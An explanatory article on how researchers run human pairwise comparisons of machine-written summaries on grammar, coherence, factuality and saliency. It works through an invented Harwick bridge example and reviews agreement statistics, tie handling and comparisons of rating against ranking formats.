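# Human Pairwise Evaluation of Model Summaries: Grammar, Coherence, Factuality and Saliency by Majority Vote

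## What a pairwise evaluation of summaries is

Automatic summarisation turns one or more documents into a short text that keeps the important content. A program that does this is called a system, and is now usually a large language model. A pairwise evaluation tests which of two systems summarises better. Researchers have both systems summarise the same set of source texts, then show each source and its two summaries to people called annotators. The annotators say which summary is better on grammar (whether the sentences are well formed), coherence (whether the sentences fit together), factuality (whether the source supports everything in the summary) and saliency (whether the summary includes the important content). Several annotators judge each pair, and the answer that more than half of them give becomes the result.

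The outcome is an easily understood number, such as 61 wins in 100 comparisons. It is more trustworthy for grammar and coherence than for factuality because of how the procedure works.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Take an invented news item:

> The council of Harwick voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Road bridge for eleven weeks from 3 March. In January engineers found cracks in two of the bridge's six supports. The repairs will cost £2.4 million, and the county will pay half. About 9,000 vehicles cross the bridge each day. Drivers will have to use the ring road.

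System A and system B each summarise it:

> **Summary A.** Harwick's Mill Road bridge will close for eleven weeks from 3 March after engineers found cracks in two of its supports, and the repairs will cost £4.2 million.

> **Summary B.** Harwick council voted to close the Mill Road bridge for eleven weeks from 3 March. Two supports are cracked. The repairs will cost £2.4 million. The county will pay half.

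Summary A is written well enough for a newspaper, but it transposes the digits of the repair bill. Summary B is dull to read but matches the source throughout.

In a real study, the bridge story would be one of perhaps 30 to 100 sources. The researchers draw these at random from a test collection because they might unintentionally favour one system if they picked by hand. Many studies use CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with summaries of about three sentences, or XSum, which has single-sentence summaries. Each system writes one summary per source.

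The researchers then randomly choose which summary appears first for each item. The annotator sees the summaries labeled only "Summary 1" and "Summary 2", while the researchers keep a record of which system wrote each one.

The annotator reads the source before answering, because otherwise they couldn't tell that a summary's £4.2 million should be £2.4 million. *SummEval* (2020), a collection of human ratings of news summaries, has its judges read the article carefully first. Some studies replace the source with another text. In *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (2023), annotators saw a target summary and chose which of two system summaries reflected its content more accurately, with "Neither" as a third option. Because annotators judge accuracy against the target, any mistake in it is treated as correct.

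Three annotators answering four questions give twelve answers per item, or 1,200 for a study of 100 items. Once the answers are in, the researchers use the key to turn "Summary 1" and "Summary 2" back into A and B. For the bridge story the votes might look like this:

| Question | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | A | tie | A | A wins |
| Coherence | A | A | A | A wins |
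| Factuality | tie | B | tie | tie |
| Saliency | A | B | tie | no majority |

Only annotator 2 checked the repair bill. The other two found nothing wrong with either summary, so the majority vote on factuality is a tie, even though only one summary contains a false figure. On saliency the three annotators gave three different answers, so the researchers need a rule for such splits. Wang, Lin and Kao (2026), in *SCURank*, required two votes for a win and counted one vote each plus one tie as a tie. Researchers usually use three voters to reduce noise. *AgreeSum* (2021) asked raters whether an article contained all the information in a summary, and took the majority of three answers to reduce the variance of its results.

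Last, the researchers count wins, ties and losses for each question over all items. In *Improving abstractive summarization with energy-based re-ranking*, Pernes, Mendes and Martins (2022) had two linguists compare summaries from three systems, pair by pair, on 60 articles. One comparison was between BART, a widely used summarisation model, and a version that generated several BART summaries and picked the most promising. For factual consistency on CNN/DailyMail articles, the linguists preferred the new version 13% of the time and plain BART 7% of the time, and called the rest ties. The new version's win rate is therefore 13% if ties are included in the denominator and 65% if they are not, so reporting only one of these figures would mislead readers.

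### Why people do the judging

Software can score a summary in milliseconds. The standard metric, ROUGE, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary, usually written by a person. Pernes and colleagues say that ROUGE correlates poorly with human judgement.

In the bridge story, summary A gets the repair bill wrong, but against a reference with the correct figure it loses at most one matching word out of 28. Summary B loses at least as much for using "closure" where a reference would probably have "close".

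The choice of reference can also change which summary scores higher. Wang and colleagues, whose SCURank method ranks candidate summaries by their content, scored two summaries of an article on the Hainan gibbon against each of three human-written references. One summary scored higher than the other against the first and third references (0.452 to 0.405, and 0.541 to 0.400) but lower against the second (0.247 to 0.324).

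Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT*, measured the problem on a larger scale. On single summaries in the SummEval data, ROUGE's correlation with expert ratings ranged from about 0.10 to 0.33, depending on the variant and the criterion. Ranking whole systems is easier because errors on single summaries partly cancel. At that level, ROUGE-1, the single-word version, reached 0.74 for consistency and 0.51 for coherence. They also tested twelve automatic evaluators, including ChatGPT, on pairs of summaries for which people had already chosen the better one. The evaluators matched the human choice between 50% and 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

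Automatic scores and human preferences sometimes conflict. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) presents a method that assembles a summary from the best sentences of several drafts. The method lowered ROUGE-1 from 44.1 to 39.2 with BART and from 39.0 to 26.4 with Llama-3-8B. Yet in a blind comparison of 100 pairs, people preferred the assembled summary 61 times and the ordinary one 26 times, with 10 pairs judged the same and 3 unsure.

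Language models now also judge summaries, and often do better than ROUGE. In *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models voted on the accuracy of summaries. Their majority vote correlated with human judgements at 0.84 on SummEval, but only at 0.40 on long scientific papers. Researchers who want to replace human annotators with models must therefore first collect good human annotations to compare the models against.

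### Where the practice came from

The first standard procedure came from the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC) and their successor, the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), where research groups submitted summaries of the same documents and a few expert judges assessed them. In *A Training-Free Mixture-of-Agents Framework for Multi-Document Summarization using LLMs and Knowledge Graphs* (2026), participants still rate anonymous summaries much as DUC judges did, from "Very Poor" to "Very Good" on grammaticality, non-redundancy, referential clarity, and structure and coherence.

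Crowdsourcing then let researchers hire dozens of untrained judges for a few minutes each, on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. These workers followed procedures designed for a handful of experts, with little adjustment.

The field had little agreement on how people should evaluate summaries. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) surveyed summarisation papers from the main computational linguistics venues between 2017 and 2019. Of the 105 that presented a new system, only 58 included a new human comparison of systems. Those 58 papers contained 95 separate studies, of which 43 used Likert ratings (a score for each summary on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5) and 14 used pairwise comparison. The rest ranked whole sets of summaries, picked out the best and the worst, or had people answer questions from the summary. Content was the most common subject, assessed in 65 studies,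 while 34 assessed fluency and 8 assessed faithfulness.

Crowd workers supplied the judgements in 49 studies, and 47 of the 95 used no statistical test. Only 26 described their annotation design in full. Without a full description, "100 summaries with three annotations each" could mean that three people judged every summary or that 300 people judged one each, which Steen and Markert point out are very different experiments.

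Developers had also begun using pairwise choices to train systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two outputs, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the system then learns to write what that model scores highly. Gao and colleagues took their pairs from a dataset of this kind, built on summaries of Reddit posts. A system trained this way can pick up the annotators' habits, such as a bias toward smooth prose.

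Ratings are still common in 2026, but pairwise votes are also in regular use. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) shows annotators six unlabelled summaries in random order and collects four scores for each, followed by an overall ranking. For their main human test of SCURank, Wang and colleagues took 30 articles from each of two collections and hired three Mechanical Turk workers per article. The workers rated faithfulness, conciseness and completeness separately, and the majority rule applied only to a final question about overall preference. On XSum, SCURank won 12 of the 30 comparisons (40%), tied 12 (40%) and lost 6 (20%).

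Nguyen and colleagues came closer to the four-question form. They tested whether their system improves its own summaries when it criticises and rewrites them. Evaluators saw 90 sources, each with the first draft and the rewrite in random order, and chose between the two on clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. They could answer "equal", and had to justify each choice in at least 50 characters. The rewrite got 97% of the preferences on coverage, 62% on accuracy and 46% on clarity. The paper still has gaps of the kind Steen and Markert complained of. The results table gives no tie rates, so the rewrite could have narrowly lost on clarity or led comfortably among evaluators who saw a difference. The number of evaluators is also unclear, because the text describes three graduate students and the table lists 29 evaluators.

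### Two meanings of reliability

When researchers call a pairwise evaluation reliable, they may mean that annotators agree about individual items, or that repeating the study would put the systems in the same order. A repeat can produce the same order even if annotators disagree about individual items.

Agreement on items needs a correction for luck, because annotators who answer at random will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, makes it this way:

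κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators compare 100 pairs on factuality. Each answers "tie" 80 times, "A" 10 times and "B" 10 times, and they give the same answer on 74 pairs. Chance alone would make them agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.66 of the pairs, so kappa is (0.74 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.24, which is low. If they had used the three answers equally often, chance agreement would have been 0.33, and the same 74 matches would have given a kappa of 0.61. Ties are often the most common answer on factuality, and raw agreement can be high for that reason alone.

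Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and when some answers are missing, and on ordered scales it can count small disagreements less than large ones. For both coefficients, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Nguyen and colleagues report an alpha of 0.784 across their questions, which is high for this kind of work. Wang and colleagues cannot report a coefficient for their sentence-assembling method because only one student judged each pair.

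Some agreement figures don't make a fair correction. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) had three workers rank five summaries of each source. It took the highest of the three rank correlations between pairs of workers for each source, then averaged these values across sources. Workers who ranked at random would score roughly 0.35 on that measure.

A different calculation, split-half reliability, measures how stable the order of the systems is. Steen and Markert randomly divided their judgements into two halves that shared no annotators or documents, computed every system's score in each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. For coherence and repetition, split-half reliability was between 0.91 and 0.98, even though alpha was only between 0.18 and 0.43.

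Averaging explains the gap. If every vote, on every item, has a 60% chance of going to system A, two annotators agree no more often than chance predicts, and kappa is zero. Yet over 300 independent votes, A's share will nearly always fall between 54% and 66%, and A will win almost every repeat of the study. However, split-half reliability comes out high when the systems differ widely in quality, as some of Steen and Markert's did. With only two systems, the correlation is useless because two points always lie on a line, so the useful check is whether the same system wins in both halves.

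Averaging removes only the errors that annotators don't share. If two in three people overlook the £4.2 million in one half of the data, two in three will probably overlook it in the other half too, and the results from both halves will match even though the summary is wrong.

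## The four questions: grammar, coherence, factuality and saliency

Annotators answer the question on the screen, whatever name the researchers later give the result. Researchers could put the four criteria to them like this, with "no difference" as a further answer to each:

| Criterion | Question | What the annotator must read |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Which summary has fewer errors of spelling, punctuation and sentence structure? | The two summaries |
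| Coherence | In which summary do the statements fit together better, so that you can follow it from start to finish? | The two summaries |
| Factuality | Which summary makes fewer claims that the source contradicts or does not support? | The two summaries, and the source again for every claim |
| Saliency | Which summary gives more of the important content of the source, and less that is unimportant? | The two summaries and the whole source |

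Annotators can answer the grammar and coherence questions in a minute. For factuality they have to return to the source repeatedly, and for saliency they have to form an opinion about the source as a whole.

### Grammar and coherence

Grammar concerns single sentences. *SummEval* calls it fluency and lists the faults to look for: formatting problems, capitalisation errors and obviously ungrammatical sentences such as fragments. Neither summary of the Harwick bridge story has any of these, so the correct answer is a tie. Two of the three invented annotators still chose summary A, presumably because it reads more smoothly, which is a matter of style rather than grammar.

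Good systems make few grammatical errors. The experts in SummEval gave T5 and BART, two systems from 2019, 4.93 and 4.90 out of 5 for fluency. They gave the same systems 4.00 and 4.18 for coherence, which left more room to distinguish systems.

Coherence concerns how statements build on each other. SummEval takes its definition from the DUC guidelines, under which a summary should not be "just a heap of related information". Summary A is more coherent because its "after" connects the closure to the cracks, while summary B states the two facts without connecting them. "Two supports are cracked" could move to the end of summary B without a noticeable difference.

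Grammar and coherence overlap in short summaries. Summary A is a single sentence, so its coherence is hard to separate from its grammar. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023), a study of what drives people's preferences between summaries, left out coherence because its summaries were brief and coherence would have overlapped with fluency. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* uses a single coherence question to cover organisation, grammar and ease of reading. Combining grammar and coherence loses little information when grammatical errors are rare.

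### Factuality

To judge factuality, the annotator has to split the summary into claims and check each one against the source. Summary A makes five claims: the bridge will close, the closure will last eleven weeks, it will start on 3 March, engineers found cracks in two supports, and the repairs will cost £4.2 million. Only the last claim is wrong. Every claim in summary B matches the source, so B should win.

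A claim can fail because the source contradicts it, as it does the £4.2 million, or because the source doesn't mention it, as would be the case if summary A had added that the bridge dates from 1931. Researchers call the second kind of error an unsupported addition or an extrinsic hallucination. It is more work to confirm because the annotator must read the whole source to be sure that the detail is missing. An annotator in a hurry may assume that the detail is there and they overlooked it.

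*Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with both an unsupported addition and a contradiction. A BBC article reports that St Michael's Hospital is joining other British centres to set up a register of a rare condition in twins. One system wrote that a hospital in Swansea was setting up the register, but the article never mentions Swansea. Another wrote that a hospital in Worcestershire had become the first in the UK to set one up, which contradicts the statement that St Michael's was joining others. The BBC's own one-sentence summary placed the work in Bristol, which the article doesn't mention either, although the hospital is there.

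An annotator who checks only against the source must mark both Bristol and Swansea as unsupported, while one who checks against world knowledge would accept Bristol. Some researchers use separate terms for these two standards. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) call a summary faithful if it follows from the source, but count support from world knowledge as enough for factuality. Cao and colleagues, however, told their annotators to judge "factuality" against the source document.

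The error count depends heavily on whether details are checked against the source or against the world. Cao and colleagues tested their method on 240 machine-written summaries in which people had labelled all 835 names, dates, quantities and similar details. The labellers found that 252 details did not follow from the source, but 118 of those were true anyway. The error rate is therefore 30% when details are checked against the source and 16% when they are checked against the world.

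The sources used to check claims can also change whether human or model summaries score higher. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* compares summaries by people with summaries by five language models, partly with four programs that split each summary into claims and verify them. One of the five collections pairs scientific papers with news articles written for the public. When the programs could consult only the paper, the human texts scored 0.689 and the models averaged 0.741. When the programs could also search the web, the human texts scored higher than the models, as they did on the other four collections with or without web search. The journalists had explained the science with correct background that was absent from the papers.

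Which rule is right depends on the purpose. A source check tests whether a system reports what it was given, and annotators have everything they need on the screen. A world check is closer to what most readers care about, but it takes searching and sometimes expertise. If the Harwick story had printed the wrong repair bill, a summary that silently corrected it would fail the source check and pass the world check. Annotators therefore need to know which rule applies. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* instructed them to consult the source first, and to use credible outside references for general knowledge that the source takes for granted. Its faithfulness scores are therefore not directly comparable with those from a study that allows only the source.

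Recent models still make both kinds of error. The same team had each of its five models write an abstract of the team's own unpublished paper, and found eight errors in the five abstracts. Claude Opus 4.6 counted eight linguistic measures where the paper has seven, and named Cohen's kappa as the agreement coefficient where the paper uses Krippendorff's alpha. GPT-5.4 wrote that Claude had come closest to the human summaries, when GPT had. Qwen3.5 assigned part of a range of score differences to one fact-checking program, a breakdown that is not in the paper. All of these errors sound plausible, and a reader without the paper could not have caught any of them.

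Pairwise questions are also hard to answer when both summaries contain errors. Suppose summary B gave the closing date as 13 March. Each summary would then have one error, so counting errors would produce a tie, although a driver would probably mind the wrong date more than the wrong price. Cao and colleagues asked annotators which summary had fewer unfounded facts, and also let them answer "equally non-factual". When both summaries contained errors, some annotators picked the one with fewer, and others chose "equally non-factual".

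### Claims on which careful readers differ

So far we have treated every claim as either supported by the source or not, but Koupaee and colleagues argue that for some claims there is no single correct answer. They call a summary ambiguous if, in the context of the source, it has several correct interpretations that lead to opposite judgements of its faithfulness. A vague phrase is not ambiguous in this sense if the source supports it on every reading.

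They sort the causes into 16 types, most of which fall into three groups:

- **Implicit reasoning.** A source says that a boy's parents rescued him from a pit. The summary says that they "jumped in and pulled him to safety". They may well have jumped in, but the source doesn't say so.
- **Meaning.** A source describes a "converted trawler" and the summary calls it a fishing boat. Whether that is accurate depends on what one thinks a trawler becomes when someone converts it.
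- **Context.** A source reports good evidence that cannabis helps with chronic pain and some other conditions, and little or none for depression, headaches and epilepsy. The summary says that there is "limited or no convincing evidence that it works", which is true of only some of the conditions.

Summary A has a mild case of the first kind. Its "after" suggests that the council is closing the bridge because of the cracks, but the Harwick story reports the two in separate sentences and never states the connection. Most annotators would accept the inference, but a strict one could reasonably call it unsupported.

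To find out how common such cases are, Koupaee and colleagues had professional linguists examine 770 sentences from meeting summaries. Two experts then reviewed the linguists' answers and made the final decisions, judging 131 sentences (17%) ambiguous. If the rate were the same elsewhere and ambiguous sentences were distributed randomly, about two-thirds of items comparing two three-sentence summaries would contain at least one. Meetings are probably harder than news, because people talk loosely and a summary has to supply a lot of context, so the rate for news may be lower.

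Annotators may disagree because somebody has missed an error, as with £4.2 million, or because the sentence is ambiguous, as with "jumped in". In the second case, they may all have read carefully, and a further vote would only show which interpretation is more popular. Koupaee and colleagues recommend finding the ambiguous sentences first and judging faithfulness on the rest. When they removed sentences that people had marked as ambiguous, the verdicts of automatic checkers agreed better with the human labels. More precise instructions can also settle some cases in advance, for example by telling annotators whether to accept an obvious inference.

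### Saliency

Saliency depends on what the annotator thinks is important. Both summaries of the bridge story report the closure, its length, its starting date, the cracks and a repair cost. Summary B adds the council's vote and the county's share of the bill. Neither mentions the ring road, which is probably what a driver most needs to know. An annotator who values the extra facts will choose B, while one who finds them trivial will call it a tie or prefer A for leaving them out. The three invented annotators gave three different answers, all of them reasonable.

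Definitions of saliency only partly settle which points are important. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* defines key points as those that "a knowledgeable reader of the source would consider essential", but the annotator still has to imagine such a reader. Definitions also differ in how they treat unimportant content. SummEval tells annotators to penalize redundancy and excess information under relevance, its name for saliency. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* has a separate criterion for wordiness, called conciseness, so a long summary can score well on informativeness and badly on conciseness. Two studies could therefore pick different winners on saliency for the same pair of summaries.

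Yixin Liu, Alexander Fabbri and colleagues made the judgement more concrete in RoSE, a collection of human judgements described in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2023). Annotators first break a human-written reference summary into atomic content units, which are statements too small to split. For example, "Sterling gave an interview last week suggesting he might want to leave" becomes one unit about the interview and another about what it suggested. Other annotators then mark, yes or no, whether each system's summary contains each unit, and the summary's basic score is the share of units it contains.

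One possible reference for the bridge story is "The Mill Road bridge will close for eleven weeks from 3 March, and drivers will have to use the ring road." It has four units: the closure, its length, its starting date and the ring road. Summaries A and B each contain three of them, so they tie. Another possible reference is "The Mill Road bridge will close for eleven weeks for repairs costing £2.4 million, half of it from the county." Its units are the closure, its length, the cost and the county's half of it. Summary B contains all four, and summary A contains only two.

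The annotators who check the units no longer have to judge what matters, because the writer of the reference has already decided that. This makes answers more consistent, but with a single reference it also makes them depend on one person's choice of what matters. The second reference also shows that the criteria are not fully independent. Summary A mentions the cost but gives the wrong figure, so the factual error also lowers its saliency by one unit.

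### Questions that measure two things at once

Some overlap comes from the researchers' own wording. For their human evaluation, Cao and colleagues showed annotators pairs of summaries of 150 BBC articles, in random order, and asked which was more factual. Their guideline lists five questions. Four are about support from the source: whether dates, places and quantities match, whether the summary contains anything that cannot be inferred, whether it stretches the meaning, and whether relationships, events and causes are as the source has them. But the first question on the list, whether the summary accurately captures the important information in the document, is mostly about saliency.

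The stray question about important information probably worked against the system under test. Cao and colleagues had trained a model to avoid details that the source does not support, and a model can do this by saying less. For an article on a cancer research centre, ordinary BART wrote that the University of Manchester had been awarded £3.5 million to help fund it, a figure that does not appear in the article. The new model wrote only that details of the centre "have been revealed". This sentence is safer but leaves out the funding, so an annotator who took the question seriously might have preferred BART's. Annotators still chose the new model 39.3% of the time and BART 23.3%. The final instruction asked for the more faithful summary, so most of them may have ignored the stray question, but we can't tell from the votes how many did.

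Annotators also mix up criteria that researchers define separately. One summary in SummEval describes a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover and says the incident was "caught on camera camera camera". Experts gave it 5.0 out of 5 for consistency with the source and 1.7 for fluency, while crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. The crowd workers noticed the error but treated it partly as a factual problem.

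Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, had this problem on a larger scale. They collected about 20,000 judgements of summaries in eight languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Hebrew and Yoruba. In earlier experiments they had used SummEval's four criteria, and agreement between annotators was close to zero. They concluded that people struggled to tell the criteria apart, and reduced them to two, coherence (including grammar) and completeness (how well the summary captures the main ideas). Agreement in the final study was moderate.

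Fewer criteria may not be the whole reason. Mondshine and colleagues also damaged a third of the summaries on purpose, because scores in an earlier round had bunched together. Annotators agree more easily when some summaries are obviously bad, and coefficients that correct for chance tend to be low when nearly all the scores are alike. The study therefore doesn't prove that annotators can't handle four questions. Its second criterion, completeness, also covers some factual errors. To damage completeness, the researchers swapped names within a summary, so that in their example Britney Spears becomes a former president. With no question about factuality, annotators could record this error only as a lack of completeness.

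### Why researchers ask separately

Given these difficulties, asking only which summary is better overall would be simpler, but each annotator would then decide for themselves how much a wrong figure counts against a pleasant style, and the result would not show what they decided.

Hu and colleagues tried to recover those private weights. They took 5,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts for which people working for OpenAI had chosen the better summary overall, and listed properties of each summary. GPT-4 judged some of these properties, such as whether the summary was fluent and how many inaccurate facts it contained. A fact counted as inaccurate if it contradicted the post or added something the post did not mention. Simpler programs measured other properties, such as the summary's length and how much of the post it covered, which they measured by matching its wording to the post.

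To rank the properties they used the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. Each property *i* has a strength *p*, and the model estimates the chance that it beats property *j* as

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Whenever people preferred one summary, Hu and colleagues counted each of its properties as having beaten each property of the other, leaving out any that the two shared. Some of the resulting strengths were:

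| Property of the summary | Strength |
|---|---|
| Serves the same purpose as the post | 0.0742 |
| Clear and unambiguous | 0.0591 |
| Same style as the post | 0.0499 |
| Fluent | 0.0428 |
| Covers much of the post | 0.0395 |
| No inaccurate facts | 0.0377 |
| Two inaccurate facts | 0.0142 |
| Many inaccurate facts | 0.0067 |

By the formula, having no inaccurate facts beats having many 85% of the time, so people did penalise summaries with many errors. But fluency beats having no inaccurate facts 53% of the time, and clarity beats it more often than that. Having a single inaccurate fact was not among the ten most or ten least favoured properties. People were harder on inaccurate facts that involved a quantity, place, time or possession. Having at least one of these was the seventh least favoured property, with a strength of 0.0160, although summaries with several errors often have this property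 too. The £4.2 million in summary A is an inaccurate quantity, so it would probably count against A, but we could not tell from an overall vote how much it mattered compared with A's smoother style.

The strengths are rough estimates. A property gets credit whenever a summary that has it wins, even if the summary won for another reason, and Hu and colleagues found that well-written summaries also tended to have fewer inaccuracies. When they checked a sample by hand, GPT-4 was right about inaccurate facts 89% of the time. The strengths also vary with the material. For news articles, people tended to prefer longer summaries that covered more of the source.

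Separate questions can show that a system is strong on one criterion and weak on another, as in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. Crowd workers scored summaries by people and by five models from 1 to 5 on each criterion. The human summaries beat every model on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points, but trailed GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25 points. A smaller test on 120 sources found the same pattern. Against the average of the five models, the human summaries had win rates of 71% on informativeness, 68% on faithfulness and 42% on coherence.

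The human summaries also won overall, with win rates between 66% and 90% depending on the model and the collection. The researchers derived these rates from the annotators' rankings of six summaries, not from judgements of single pairs. They counted how often one summary ranked above another and averaged over annotators and sources, without a majority vote. The annotators ranked the summaries after giving the four scores, so they had just checked each summary for content and errors, and may have given these more weight than people who are simply asked which summary they prefer.

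## Choosing between two summaries compared with rating each one

Researchers could instead show annotators one summary at a time and ask for a score. Suppose two annotators rate the coherence of the Harwick summaries from 1 to 5. A strict annotator gives summary A a 3 and summary B a 2, while a lenient one gives them a 5 and a 4. Their scores differ, but both find A more coherent, so they would have given the same answer if they had been asked to choose between the two.

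### What a comparison gains and loses

Ratings work best if everyone means the same thing by a 4. *Optimizing the role of human evaluation in LLM-based spoken document summarization systems* (2024) points out that raters start from different baselines, particularly when a study doesn't calibrate the scale. Mieskes, Loza Mencía and Kronsbein (2020), in *A Data Set for the Analysis of Text Quality Dimensions*, note that even one annotator has trouble staying consistent, because each new score has to fit with all the earlier ones. A choice between two summaries doesn't depend on earlier answers.

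A strict annotator who rates every system does little harm, because the low scores affect all of them. Inconsistent annotators are a bigger problem. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, had crowd workers rate news summaries from 1 to 5 for factual consistency, then asked some of them to repeat the work a week later. On average, a worker's second rating differed from the first by 0.92 points. The mean scores of the four systems on CNN/DailyMail articles differed by at most 0.16 points. Detecting such a small gap takes many ratings when individual ratings change that much.

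A comparison also makes some errors easier to notice. An annotator who sees £4.2 million in one Harwick summary and £2.4 million in the other knows that at least one figure is wrong and where to look in the source. An annotator gets no such hint when reading summary A alone, or when both summaries contain the same wrong figure.

The main drawback of choosing between two summaries is that the result doesn't show how good either one is. A system can win 61 comparisons out of 100 whether both systems are excellent or both invent figures in every summary. A win rate also depends on the opponent, so researchers can't compare a 61% win rate against a weak system with one against a strong system. A plain choice also doesn't record whether the winner was slightly or much better, although some studies add "much better" as an answer.

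### Forced choice, ties, and two kinds of tie

Some studies make annotators choose one summary, so they can't avoid a hard decision by answering "tie". Even a slight preference will then show up over many votes. But if the summaries are equally good on the criterion, annotators have to guess or choose for some other reason.

Mieskes and colleagues used forced choice to compare seven systems on 49 topics. For each pair of summaries, seven Mechanical Turk workers picked the left or the right one on each of six criteria. On overall quality, the winning summary got 74.3% of the votes on average, with an alpha of 0.20. On non-redundancy, it got 66.4%, with an alpha of 0.02. Random voting by seven workers would give the winning summary 65.6% on average, so the workers barely agreed on which summary was less repetitive.

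If researchers allow ties, how often people choose them depends heavily on the question. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people talk to two anonymous chatbots at once and compare them on five questions. They answered "tie" 10% of the time when asked for an overall winner, but 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. Many ordinary conversations probably give people no reason to distrust either chatbot. Similarly, factuality questions produce many ties because annotators often find no error in either summary.

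A tie doesn't necessarily mean that the systems are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest requests and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the gap between the models' overall ratings made little difference. But Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found more ties between models that beat each other about equally often. Both results can hold because models with different overall ratings can still be closely matched head to head.

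With a single tie option, researchers also can't tell whether annotators thought both summaries were accurate or both were wrong, as with the two who answered "tie" on factuality in the Harwick example. Separate answers, "both accurate" and "both inaccurate", would show which they meant and restore some information about how accurate the summaries are in absolute terms. If a study of 100 items has 60 ties, it matters a great deal whether 55 of them are "both accurate" or "both inaccurate".

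Separate tie options work well for factuality because a summary either has an unsupported claim or it doesn't. For coherence, each annotator would have to decide what counts as good, which brings back the problem of the shared scale. When one summary wins, these options also don't show whether it is good in absolute terms, since it may just have fewer errors than the other. To find out, researchers would have to ask about each summary separately as well.

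### The number of comparisons

Comparing every system with every other takes k(k − 1)/2 pairs per source, where k is the number of systems. Four systems make six pairs, and ten make 45. The seven systems in Mieskes and colleagues' study made 21 pairs per topic. With 49 topics, seven workers per pair and six criteria, this came to 43,218 judgements.

Researchers can save work by leaving out some pairs, but then the systems don't all face the same opponents. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contrastive ESA* that a system compared only with the best ones is at a disadvantage. A statistical model such as Bradley-Terry can correct for this, although its estimates are harder to interpret than a simple average. Petrova and colleagues ranked 28 chatbots, which make 378 possible pairs. They used an algorithm to choose the pairs whose outcome was most uncertain, and computed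 the ranking with a version of Bradley-Terry that handles ties.

Best-worst scaling collects relative judgements with fewer decisions than comparing every pair. The annotator sees a set of summaries and picks only the best and the worst. With four summaries, these two picks settle five of the six pairs, because the best beats the other three and the middle two beat the worst. The order of the middle two remains unknown. A system's score is usually the share of sets in which annotators picked it as best minus the share in which they picked it as worst. A system picked as best in 40 of 100 sets and as worst in 15 would score 0.25.

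In best-worst scaling with four summaries, annotators still have to check each one against the source, so the method saves work mostly because they don't have to reread the same summaries in different pairs. With only two summaries, it is the same as a forced choice.

### Experiments with summaries

Steen and Markert compared ratings with rankings for judging coherence and repetition. They took 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, each with five summaries: four written by systems and one by a person. For each criterion, annotators rated the summaries from 1 to 7 in one study and ranked them from best to worst, without ties, in another. Each study had 60 annotators in groups of three, and each group judged the summaries of five articles. The annotators did not see the articles, since they could judge both criteria from the summaries alone.

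For coherence, ranking had an alpha of 0.43 and rating only 0.22. Ranking also took less annotator time to reach a stable result. For repetition, rating did better, with an alpha of 0.27 against 0.18, probably because most summaries had no repetition to judge. More than half of the ratings were 7, the top score, and annotators complained that the summaries were hard to rank. Ranking forces annotators to invent an order for five faultless summaries that they could otherwise give the same score.

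Tang, Fabbri and colleagues ran a similar experiment on factuality, comparing ratings with best-worst scaling. They used 100 articles from each of two collections, with summaries by four systems and three annotators per block of five articles. They also tried a 10-point scale, and a version of best-worst scaling in which the annotator scored the gap between the best and the worst summary from 1 to 3. The paper prints the results multiplied by 100; on the usual scale they are:

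| Format | CNN/DailyMail: alpha | CNN/DailyMail: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Rating, 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst scaling with gap score | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

On CNN/DailyMail, best-worst scaling was much more reliable than the 5-point rating. On XSum, where the systems differed more in quality, the two methods were similarly reliable.

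The two experiments seem to lead to opposite advice. Steen and Markert suggest ratings when many summaries are similar on a criterion, whereas Tang, Fabbri and colleagues recommend best-worst scaling in that case. But summaries can be similar because none of them has a fault, such as repetition, or because their faults differ so slightly that annotators would score them all 4 or 5. A relative format helps only in the second case, where there is a difference to find. Best-worst scaling also spares annotators from ordering the summaries in the middle, which is the hardest part of a full ranking.

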